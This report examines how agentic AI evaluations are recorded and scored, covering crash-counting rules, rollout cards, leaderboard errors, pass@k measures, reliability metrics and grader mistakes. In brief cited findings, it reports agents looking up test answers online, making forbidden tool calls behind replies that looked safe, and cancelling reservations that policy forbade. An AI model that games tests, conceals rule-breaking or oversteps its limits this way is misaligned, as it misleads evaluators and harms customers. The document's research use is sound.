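In June 2026, the collection held the EvalEval Coalition's records of 101,955 results for 5,816 models. The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every result from an agentic benchmark lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits, so someone comparing two agents in this collection could not have learned whether one had been allowed to work longer than the other.

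A setting that is missing from the collection may still exist in a paper's appendix or a tester's files. The software reads structured records and leaderboards, and it counts a setting as absent if nobody entered it there. When a field is empty in every record, the most likely reason is that none of the sources supplies it. The audit is strong evidence of what readers can easily find, but weaker evidence of what testers recorded.

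The coalition has since changed its definition of reproducibility. The system now checks for eight items, including the harness and its version for every run, and the number of attempts for agents. Under this definition, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of combinations have at least one item undisclosed, in a collection that has grown to 134,652. The fall from 96.5% does not show that reporting has improved, since both the test and the collection have changed. The new definition also makes it easier for a result to pass if its record omits that an agent was involved, because the system then skips the items that apply only to agents.

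The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. Much of the shortfall reflects how far the project had got rather than how well benchmark makers document their work, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically generated card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and those without one were 11% complete. The median benchmark had no card, so its score comes mostly from the few fields that accompany any published result.

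For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second result to check it against. That party was usually not the developer. According to the EvalEval Coalition's current site, outsiders supplied the results for 92% of pairs. Agentic benchmarks had the highest share of results reported only by developers, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

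The coalition gives two very different rates of disagreement between reporting parties. The lower rate, 7.2%, is a share of the roughly 900 pairings with more than one reporter, so about 65 pairings contained a disagreement of more than 5% of the metric's range. The higher rate, 51.9%, counts individual metrics and includes only the 181 cases in which different organizations' scores could be compared, 94 of which showed a disagreement. The two counts of disagreements are fairly close, but the first total is about five times the second. The first total probably includes many pairings in which the parties reported different metrics, where no disagreement could appear.

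The higher figure better measures how often two organizations disagree when they report the same thing. But it rests on only 181 cases, and some of the disagreements may be matching errors. In one of the coalition's examples, one organization reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organizations may not have tested the same one. A clearer case is GPT-5, whose published scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The current site gives a figure of 21% for disagreement between parties, again for a larger collection.

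### Who will fill in the forms?

An obvious objection to all these proposals is that developers already leave much of the model card blank and could easily fill in even less of a longer form. One of the coalition's 28 fields, a link to a plan registered before the test, was empty for every benchmark. There is also little evidence so far that the new documents help anyone make better decisions. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their format has not yet been shown to be useful. Interviewees mostly liked the coalition's system, but the coalition had recruited them through its members' networks.

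Supporters reply that software can do most of the documentation work. A harness needs the model's settings, the time limit and the number of attempts to run a test, so it could save them with almost no extra effort. The EvalEval Coalition guide for developers recommends steps such as publishing the harness version and a link to the configuration, and describes its recommendations as mostly low-effort. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), who propose another format called ReproEvalCard, found similar gaps in 55 papers on systems that chain several steps around a language model. Controls on randomness were missing from 75% of the papers and records of the intermediate steps from 61%, though software could have saved both.

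*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system that supervises agents analysing brain scans and creates records automatically. Before an analysis, it can save a "commitment card" with the question, the permitted methods and the criteria for success, sealed so that any later change is detectable. Afterwards, it produces a "claim card" with the conclusion and the checks that the conclusion passed or failed.

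In a study of schizophrenia, a server fault caused a general-purpose coding agent to take over part of the work. The hypothesis predicted a difference in one direction, but the agent counted any statistically significant difference as support. The system's automatic review missed the mistake, but a person found it by inspecting the saved code and outputs. The researchers then added a check for the direction of an effect.

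Automatic assembly therefore answers the objection for technical settings, but not for people's decisions. The shop's harness could export the time limits and a log of all 1,000 runs, but an employee would still have to write down the approval rules and the success rate required for release. Software that gathers published results also cannot recover information that the tester never released.

The coalition acknowledges that easier form-filling may also lead developers to present a complete record as proof of a good evaluation, even though a careless test can be perfectly documented.

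### The three kinds of document compared

Evaluation cards come closer to covering an agent than datasheets or model cards do, but no single format has all the necessary headings. The coalition's current list includes the harness and the number of attempts, Eval Factsheets and STREAM cover the grader's reliability, and Audit Cards cover the testers' access and payment. Another proposal, rollout cards, covers individual runs and the rule for counting them. None of the six formats has an obvious place for the actions that need a person's approval or for the cost of checking the agent's work. STREAM comes closest to a release criterion, since it requires developers to state which results would indicate a dangerous ability. The coalition deliberately leaves out any judgement of whether a score is good enough for a particular use.

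| | Datasheet | Model card | Evaluation card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A dataset | A trained model | A test, its results, or both |
| Author | The dataset's makers | The model's developer | Whoever ran or designed the test; software can supply part of it |
| Reader | People deciding whether to use the dataset | Software developers, policymakers, people affected by the model | Researchers, buyers, policymakers, journalists |
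| Moment of writing | From before data collection until release, with later updates | At each release of the model | Ideally the plan before the test and the rest afterwards |
| Agent facts covered | Test tasks and their expected outcomes | Model version, intended use, general results and limitations | Depending on the format: harness, attempts, grader, testers and their access |

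## Which runs were counted, and by what rule

An evaluation card for the invented refund agent could describe the 200 requests, the harness and the grader and still leave the 90% ambiguous. Suppose the grader passed 900 of the 1,000 runs and failed 60, and the other 40 crashed before it could judge them. The success rate is 90% if the shop counts crashes as failures, but 93.75% (900 out of 960) if it drops them.

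The difference looks larger in the failure rate, which falls from 10% to 6.25%. The choice of rule can also change which agent scores higher. A rival agent with 920 successes and no crashes would beat the refund agent under the first rule but lose to it under the second.

Dropping the crashed runs assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. If all 40 crashed runs had finished, the success rate would have been between 90% and 94%. The assumption is least safe when the crashes are concentrated in a few requests. If the 40 crashes were all five attempts at eight difficult requests, for example, dropping them would remove those requests from the test.

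### Lost runs and unstated rules

The record of runs contains the traces, the starting state of each task, and how each run ended. A reporting rule is the procedure that turns recorded runs into a published score, including how crashes are counted. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) distinguishes two failures. Evaluators may discard their runs after scoring them once, or publish a score without stating the rule used to produce it.

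Anyone with access to the shop's traces could work out both percentages, even if the shop announced only "90%". If the shop deleted the traces but stated its rule, readers would understand the 90%, but nobody could later find out how many of the crashed runs had already paid a refund.

Researchers can often use old traces to answer questions that the original evaluators did not ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed 1,056 public runs from MAESTRO, a test of teams of agents. Among runs with a recorded outcome, the median failure used 78,523 tokens and the median success used 11,586 (tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge for models). The failed tasks may have been harder, but success rates alone would not have shown this difference in token use. In another public release, they found that agents had made forbidden tool calls while giving replies that looked safe.

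The two failures can occur together. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with one group's evaluation code and 48.8% with another's. Neither group published the prompts, answers and grading inputs an outsider would need to rescore the results.

### What to do with a crashed run

Some benchmarks do state a rule, but the rules differ. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests agents' social behaviour in games, gives a zero to any run with missing or invalid actions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test in business software, counts a run as a failure if the agent calls a tool that does not exist, but excludes the run from the total if the model acting as judge breaks down.

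*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs faster, replaces interrupted runs and publishes a full account of them. Eight agents each made three scored runs on each of 32 tasks, 768 in total. Another 414 runs did not count, including 215 that ended when the connection to the model failed repeatedly, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled, and 65 valid runs older than the three most recent. A run that times out or runs out of memory counts as the agent's failure. The choice of runs depends on when and how they ended, not on their scores.

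Separating causes of failure makes sense when measuring an agent's ability, but the cause is not always clear. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that reach a provider's request limit, do not retry, and fail without reporting an error, so the testing software records a wrong answer. The provider set the limit, but a better-built agent would have waited and tried again. Outages are also more likely to interrupt long runs, so dropping or replacing interrupted runs can bias the sample towards short ones.

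A customer waiting for a refund is no better off if the provider caused the crash. The shop should therefore publish all three counts (900, 60 and 40) and the causes of the crashes, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their purpose.

### An audit of 50 repositories

In April 2026, Masters and colleagues inspected the code of 50 popular repositories, including benchmarks, evaluation tools and training software. None displayed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 11 repositories, the code counted serious failures in the score. In 31, it dropped failures without a visible count, and in nine it logged them elsewhere. These counts add up to 51 because one repository handles failures in two ways.

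The code for MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by a model, assigns a score of −1 when it cannot read the judge's verdict, then removes those rows before calculating the average. Verifiers, a training tool, instead counts an error in its scoring code as a zero. Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, came closest to good practice because it reports errors for each task by default, though users can switch this off.

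Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category and included only those that calculate scores themselves, so the result is not an estimate for all agent research. The audit covers software rather than papers, and a careful researcher could count the crashes and report them by hand. But none of the 50 tools does this automatically, so most readers probably never see the number of crashes.

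The same paper lists 37 discrepancies between ways of reporting results: 22 in task success, nine in costs or token counts, and six in timing. The list is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the paper classifies only five cases as rescoring the same output. Four of those concern costs or tokens, such as a single request that one tool counted as 260,421 tokens and another as 130,213 because they treated stored text differently. But the fifth compares two systems that wrote different software patches. Most of the remaining cases compare separate runs or reports, or measures that have the same name but different definitions.

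### Scoring the same work under different rules

Masters and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment that kept archived work fixed and changed only the rule.

| Test | Rules compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | Variants of the scoring code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | Ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp, web research | A fixed rule or a model as judge | 4.2 points |
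| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Missing patches counted as failures or left out | Gap between two systems of 15.6 or 13.3 points |
| τ-bench, customer service | Final database state or the tool calls made | 16.9 points; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | Above-median result or gold medal | 34.2% or 13.3% |

The SWE-bench Verified case most resembles the shop's problem. Two systems, SWE-agent and Agentless, used the same version of GPT-4o on 500 tasks. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of them and Agentless for four. Agentless led by 15.6 percentage points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were excluded, so the counting rule changed the gap by 2.3 points.

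Changing the definition of success has larger effects. Gold medals should be rarer than above-median results, so the MLE-Bench figures mainly show that a "pass rate" is meaningless without a definition of a pass. The reversal on τ-bench is more troubling because either grader could seem reasonable to someone who saw only the score.

Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as tasks become more complex. This is plausible because a long task involves more decisions about what to count. But the experiment compared minor variants of a rule on the simple tests and different definitions of success on some of the complex ones, so either the complexity of the tasks or the size of the rule change could explain the difference.

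### Rollout cards

Masters and colleagues propose the rollout card as a counterpart to datasheets and model cards for completed runs. One card covers a whole set of runs and has three main parts:

- The preserved record contains each run's task, environment, messages, tool calls, results, files and timing. A crash appears as the run's status, so the run does not disappear from the record.
- The registry lists every reporting rule that the evaluator applied, with its version and settings.
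- The "drops manifest" states, for each score, which runs and fields the rule used, which it filtered out, and what kinds of information the score therefore lacks.

The refund agent's registry would have one entry for success among all runs and another for success among completed runs. The manifest for the second would list the 40 crashed runs as excluded. Both manifests would also include a note that the score does not account for how long each run took, so anyone studying delays would know not to use it.

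Software can log which fields a rule reads, but a person has to explain what a reader can no longer learn from the result. The researchers' program, ERGON, produces the cards, and other software can too, because the format consists of ordinary data files.

Masters and colleagues have published 21 sets of results in this format, four of which contain labels, submissions or partial logs instead of traces. They converted existing public releases, so their work shows the value of preserving runs but not whether developers will write the cards or buyers will read them. They also acknowledge that a card cannot stop a developer from choosing a flattering measure or publishing selectively.

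### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Evaluators could also avoid many differences by sharing software. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton University, does this for nine benchmarks in programming, science, web browsing and customer service. Its software runs the tasks, logs every call to a model and adds up the cost. Each agent keeps its own "scaffold", the part of the harness that contains its prompts, tools and control logic. For the original paper, Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000.

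The team soon found in its logs that one scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks included real test questions among its examples, so it excluded that scaffold's results. The reliability page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* clearly states that it recalculates every measure on the 26 airline tasks without known faults. Princeton HAL publishes results for all 50 tasks separately.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) lists 26,597 runs on its website. According to the site, the team has stopped adding new models and now concentrates on reliability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a larger HAL collection of 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations are missing. Repeated runs are also scarce. Every score in the *TAU-bench Airline* table comes from a single attempt at each task.

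Shared software also spreads its errors to the evaluations that use it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, reanalysed HAL's published traces and found that HAL's general-purpose scaffold had lost many points on runs that were never graded. τ-bench grades a run only after the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and HAL recorded these runs as failures.

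The grader had judged only 51% of the general-purpose scaffold's runs, compared with 98% for a scaffold written for the benchmark. Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the unjudged runs. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but the rate also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change. The correction does not affect two other benchmarks, where Kapoor and colleagues found that specialized scaffolds usually did better.

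Liu also found doubled costs in 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that could be checked. One row listed $149.98 for a test that had cost $74.99. In 68% of the archived airline records, actions that the grader had performed while checking the result were listed as if the agent had taken them. This is a problem for rollout cards too, because a preserved record can itself be wrong. Each action in a trace should be labeled with who performed it.

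HAL's maintainers confirmed all three errors within five weeks and added notices to the site in October 2026. As of early November, they had not changed the original scores, costs or archives. Liu recommends printing every score with the share of runs that reached the grader, which would be 96% for the refund agent.

### The facts to record with a result

These cases, together with the earlier evidence about harnesses, suggest what an evaluator should hold fixed during a test, or at least record whenever it changes:

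- **Model version, provider and settings.** Kapoor and colleagues found that the company Together AI had put a new version of DeepSeek R1 behind the old one's name. Settings need numbers as well as labels, because "high" reasoning effort means different amounts of computation at different providers.
- **Dates of the runs.** If a provider later admits to an unannounced change, the dates show which runs it affected.
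- **Harness, prompts and tools.** Each needs a version, including any software that the harness depends on. An update to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds by removing one option.
- **Environment.** This covers the starting data, the written policy and, where a model plays the customer, that model's version and instructions.
- **Budgets.** *CRM-Agent-Bench*, for example, allows 30 turns and 1,200 seconds per task. Limits on tokens, money and retries belong here too.
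- **Number of runs.** The report should give the attempts per task and explain how the evaluator chose among any surplus runs.
- **Grader version.** τ²-bench's developers corrected the grading of its banking tasks and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. Liu found that the correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In some telecom tests, regrading old runs with newer software rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and four scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message.
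- **Crashes and missing answers.** The report should give their number, their causes and how the reporting rule treats them.

### The cost of keeping traces

Storage is rarely a good reason to discard runs. The τ-bench collection that Masters and colleagues released takes about 91 kilobytes per run, so the shop's 1,000 runs would need roughly 91 megabytes. MAESTRO's more detailed records take about 4 megabytes per run. Repeating a test can cost far more than storing its records. Kapoor and colleagues left one model out of a web-browsing benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000.

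Publishing traces has also become easier. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) announced that users can upload session files from several coding agents without converting them. Easier uploading increases the risk to privacy, because an unedited session may contain passwords, private code or customers' messages.

If the shop tested its agent on real requests, the traces would include names, orders and complaints. A rollout card can accompany a redacted or restricted release, or contain only a description, as long as the card states what is missing and why. But redaction takes time, and removing the order details may remove the evidence that a refund was due. Using invented customers would avoid most of this problem, though their requests might be less realistic.

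Licences can also prevent publication. Masters and colleagues left out original datasets that they had no right to redistribute, so readers must get these from the owners.

Published traces can also spoil a benchmark by revealing its answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had located a test's answers online. HAL therefore encrypts its traces and publishes the program that decrypts them, which keeps out automated collectors but lets researchers such as Liu read the traces.

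These are reasons to restrict access to traces, but they hardly apply to the counts. Even if the shop could not release any conversations, it could still report that there were 900 passes, 60 failures and 40 crashes.

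## Error rates: how often, how badly and how predictably an agent fails

An error rate is the share of runs that fail, under a stated definition of failure and a stated set of runs. The invented refund agent has an error rate of 10% if the shop counts the 40 crashed runs as failures. The 1,000 runs were five attempts at each of 200 requests, and the error rate doesn't show whether the agent fails occasionally on all requests or repeatedly on the same few.

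### Success on average, at least once and every time

Testers who repeat each task can calculate three success rates from the same runs:

- **Average success**, or pass@1, is the share of all runs that succeed. For the refund agent it is 90%.
- **Success in at least one of *k* runs**, or pass@*k*, credits a task if any of *k* attempts works.
- **Success in all *k* runs**, or pass^*k*, credits a task only if every one of *k* attempts works.

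Suppose 150 of the 200 requests passed all five runs, which makes pass^5 75%. The other 50 requests then account for all 100 unsuccessful runs and 150 successful ones. Each of these 50 passed at most four times, so at least 38 of them passed at least once, and pass@5 is between 94% and 100%.

If every run had an independent 90% chance of success, about 118 of the 200 requests (0.9⁵, or 59%) would pass all five runs. Chance would hardly ever raise that number to the observed 150. The agent's failures therefore cluster on certain requests. It never failed on three quarters of the 200 requests and failed 40% of the time on the rest.

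If the shop knows that failures cluster in 50 requests with something in common, such as a payment split between two cards, it can send that kind of request to an employee and leave the others to the agent. If failures were scattered evenly, the shop would have to check everything or accept the errors. Clustering also makes retries less effective. Retrying every failed run once would cut the error rate from 10% to 1% if runs were independent, but only to 4% if each of the 50 difficult requests fails 40% of the time. A retry helps only if someone notices the failure before money goes to the wrong place.

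Real agents also succeed reliably on some tasks and erratically on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never, and measures reliability by success in every run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. The median task's score hardly changed between runs, so a minority of tasks accounted for most of the variation.

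Newer models' results also vary from run to run. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Sediqin and colleagues took the earliest of five runs as the recorded result. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks by that measure, but it failed 21 of them in at least one of the other four runs.

Some failures are consistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts at a "divert" task. The share of "stop" tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved in all three attempts equalled the share it solved at least once, so it solved each of those tasks either every time or never.

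### How precise these rates are

A tester who has made *n* runs, where *n* is greater than *k*, can estimate pass^*k* by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successful ones by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example in which eight of ten runs succeed, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, while pass@8 is 100%.

*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% too literally, as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. An agent that succeeds exactly 80% of the time has a 16.8% chance of eight successes in a row. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but for one task with ten runs it can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. It varies less when averaged over many tasks, but a card should still give the number of successes for each task so readers can see how little evidence supports a dramatic figure.

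Repeating a task also tells the tester less than adding a new one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average over *M* tasks with *N* runs each:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) / *M*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a given task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs of each task shrinks only the second. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

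The shop would make the same mistake if it treated its 1,000 runs as independent and reported 90% plus or minus 1.9 points. Treating each request as one observation gives a margin of 2.4 to 3.4 points, depending on how the failures divide among the 50 difficult requests. This margin applies to requests in general and assumes the 200 are a random sample of them. If the shop picked easy ones, more runs of the same requests would not correct the bias.

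The choice between the three rates can determine whether a difference between models appears. Milletarì and Kundu used about 500 business tasks in five areas to compare Qwen-3.8-27b before and after additional training. Average success rose in every area, by between 4 and 14.5 points. The difference in the share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs was not statistically significant, and for at least one of twenty runs (pass@20) it almost vanished. They interpret this to mean that training made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. This improvement matters to a customer, who gets one attempt, but a comparison based on pass@20 would miss it.

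Measures of stability are estimated from samples, so they can differ when the tests are repeated. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two separate series under the same configuration. In one, 25.3% of 87 tasks moved between pass, partial credit and failure over five runs. In the other, on 50 of those 87 tasks, 46.0% did. At the 25.3% rate, a random draw of 50 tasks would have contained about 13 unstable ones, but they found 23.

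### Twelve measures of reliability

Success rates don't show how an agent behaves when it fails, or whether anyone could have predicted the failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics, grouped under four concerns from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

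| Group | Metrics | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; use of time, money and other resources | Repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed data formats or tool interfaces; rephrased instructions | Success under each disturbance with normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | The agent's stated confidence with its results |
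| Safety | Compliance; severity of harm | The agent's actions with a list of rules |

To calculate outcome consistency, the tester takes the share *p* of successful runs for each task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results over the tasks. A request that passes five times out of five scores 1, and one that passes three times scores 0.04. If each of the refund agent's 50 difficult requests passed three times, its outcome consistency would be (150 × 1 + 50 × 0.04)/200 = 0.76. A request that fails all five times also scores 1, so an agent can score high by being consistently wrong, and a reader needs to see the success rate as well.

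Outside readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier preprint. A card that reports such a metric should give the formula or its version, as with any reporting rule.

Calibration measures whether an agent that claims 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. The tester sorts the runs into groups by stated confidence and calculates

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share of successes − average confidence|

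where *n* is the number of runs in a group and *N* the total. If the refund agent claimed 98% confidence in every run and succeeded in 90%, its calibration would be 0.92. If it always claimed 90%, its calibration would be perfect, but an employee still couldn't tell which refunds to check. Discrimination fills this gap. It is the share of pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score combines both qualities, by subtracting from 1 the average squared difference between confidence and result.

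For severity, a model reads each run's trace and looks for broken rules. It gives the worst violation a weight of 0.25 if minor, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if serious. The severity score is 1 minus the average weight among runs with a violation. Compliance, the share of runs without a violation, records how often violations occur. The two combine into a safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average weight of those violations)

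Rabanser and colleagues average the other three groups into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a constraint, so better results elsewhere cannot offset worse safety.

Their safety score can also hide rare but serious violations. An agent with a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one with a serious violation in 1% of runs. A card should therefore list the number of errors at each severity level and describe the worst error.

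### Have agents become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also rephrased the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

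Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which introduced an earlier draft with 14 models, also calls these gains modest.

The parts improved unevenly. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools, yet some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so a better-calibrated agent may still be unable to flag its own failures. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation for all models was a wrong charge or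 refund.

These results come from one harness per benchmark, and a model judged the violations. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than the ones tested. The tested models also predate the current generation. Sediqin and colleagues compared two pairs of older and newer models on Terminal-Bench, and the newer model varied less in both pairs. But on a different benchmark Claude Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5, so whether newer models are more consistent probably depends on the kind of task.

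Separate reliability metrics are useful even for capable agents, because two agents with the same accuracy can need very different supervision, as the refund agent's clustered failures show. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent. They also accept that consistency, which a refund agent needs, is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant, for example, should give different answers each time.

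The metrics do not measure reliability in the engineering sense, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents in general have no settled definition of failure and no fixed range of demands. This objection applies much less to an agent that does one job. The shop has a written policy and a record of past requests, so it could estimate the probability that the agent makes no wrong refunds in a typical day.

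### When the grader is wrong

All these measures depend on the grader's verdicts, so grading mistakes end up in the error rate. In daily use, where there are no expected answers, businesses often have a model judge the transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether such a judge can replace a benchmark's own scoring, using 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench.

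A judge can look trustworthy because its verdicts are consistent, yet make the same mistake every time. GPT-4.1 mini, used as the judge, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, which accounted for nearly all the disagreement. The agents' success rate was 53% by the benchmark's scoring and 96% by the judge's.

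To check whether the judge or the benchmark's scoring was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any automatic verdict. They weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs and estimated that the judge had wrongly passed 39.9% of runs and wrongly failed 1.8%, while the benchmark's scoring had wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%.

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, and passed 10 when it was given the full transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six. When Im added the policy document to its prompt, it failed all 11, but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered entirely correct.

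A simple rule that used no model caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. It wrongly flagged only two of the 55 correct runs. A shop could use such a rule to catch refunds that should not have been made, provided someone has specified which requests qualify. The rule would miss a refund of the wrong amount, because a refund was due and one was made.

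Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. The two annotators agreed on whether the agent had done the task correctly in 84% of runs, but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%. After a meeting to clarify the criteria, agreement on policy compliance rose to 74%. No automatic evaluator matched the final compliance labels better than a rule that marks every run "compliant".

Agents that operate a web browser are harder to grade because the evidence may be in one screenshot among many. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares graders with human labels on two sets of runs, one of 140 and one of 106. The grader from the WebVoyager benchmark passed 45% of the runs that humans had labelled as failures in one set and 60% in the other. The paper's own grader, which matches screenshots to each requirement of the task, passed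 1% and 8%.

Regrading the agent Fara-7B's runs on WebVoyager with a new grader lowered its measured success rate from 74.6% to 37.9%. The lower figure is probably too low, since the new grader also rejected about a third of the successful runs in the labelled sets. The true rate may well lie between the two, and a report that gives only one of them without the grader's error rates would badly mislead readers.

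*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied how work is graded against a long list of criteria. Investment bankers judged 2,464 criteria for 24 tasks, such as whether a spreadsheet's formulas were correct, and two bankers agreed on 92.1% of them. Four automatic graders made errors on 9.2% to 18.5% of these criteria, and on 5.3% to 21.8% of those in a second dataset of personal-assistant tasks. One grader, Archipelago, had an error rate of 10.3% on the bankers' tasks and 21.8% on the assistant tasks, so a grader's error rate on one kind of work is a poor guide to its error rate on another.

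Dücker and colleagues also explain why accuracy is a misleading measure of a grader. The agents had met 66.3% of the bankers' criteria, so a grader that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. Such a grader's accuracy would rise as agents got better. The researchers therefore score graders on how well they identify unmet criteria.

### Correcting the refund agent's success rate

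The shop can estimate its grader's error by having people recheck a random sample of runs. Suppose they recheck 100 of the 900 passes and find 6 wrong. At that rate, about 54 of the 900 passes are false, which leaves 846 real successes in 1,000 runs, or 84.6%.

A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a percentage from a small sample, puts the share of false passes between 2.8% and 12.5% with 95% confidence. That is between 25 and 112 of the 900 passes, so the success rate is roughly between 79% and 88%, below the original 90%. This range covers only the audit's sampling error and doesn't include the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other requests.

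The same 54 false passes give very different error rates depending on the denominator. They are 6% of the passes and 5.4% of all runs. But the grader failed only 60 runs, so if those verdicts were right, 114 completed runs went wrong and the grader missed 47% of them. A grader that passed every completed run would still have been right about 88% of the time. Rosset and colleagues calculate false positives as a share of failed runs, and Im as a share of all runs, so their percentages are not directly comparable, and a card needs to state which denominator it uses.

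The correction assumes that the people who recheck the runs make no mistakes. When Rosset and colleagues showed human annotators the reasoning of their automated grader, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, almost always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the grader, but others had evidently overlooked an error. The shop's employees could also overlook errors, in which case the 6 would be too few.

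The shop should also recheck some of the 60 failures, because graders sometimes reject good work. If a tenth of those failures were really successes, the success rate would rise by 0.6 percentage points.

The share of requests that passed all five runs, 75%, also needs correcting, but the audit can't provide the correction. If all 54 false passes belonged to the 50 difficult requests, the 75% would stand. If each belonged to a different one of the 150 perfect requests, only 96 would remain, or 48%. Rechecking all five runs of a random selection of requests would settle this, but would take more of the employees' time.

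Some audits require more than a correct answer. Sediqin and colleagues accepted a recorded pass only if regrading confirmed it, the agent had produced the answer through traceable work, it had made no seriously false claim about that work, and the result was stable over five runs. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) on one benchmark and 76 of 180 (42.2%) on the other met all four conditions. A correct result fails this test if the agent cannot repeat it or if nobody could rerun its grader, so these figures are not corrected success rates.

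### Choosing the flattering figure

A developer with a dozen measures can pick the best one for the headline. The shop could truthfully announce that its agent solved at least 94% of requests, which is pass@5, or that it succeeded in 90% of runs, and leave out the 75% and the audit. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that people can game reliability metrics and create a false sense of security, or use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

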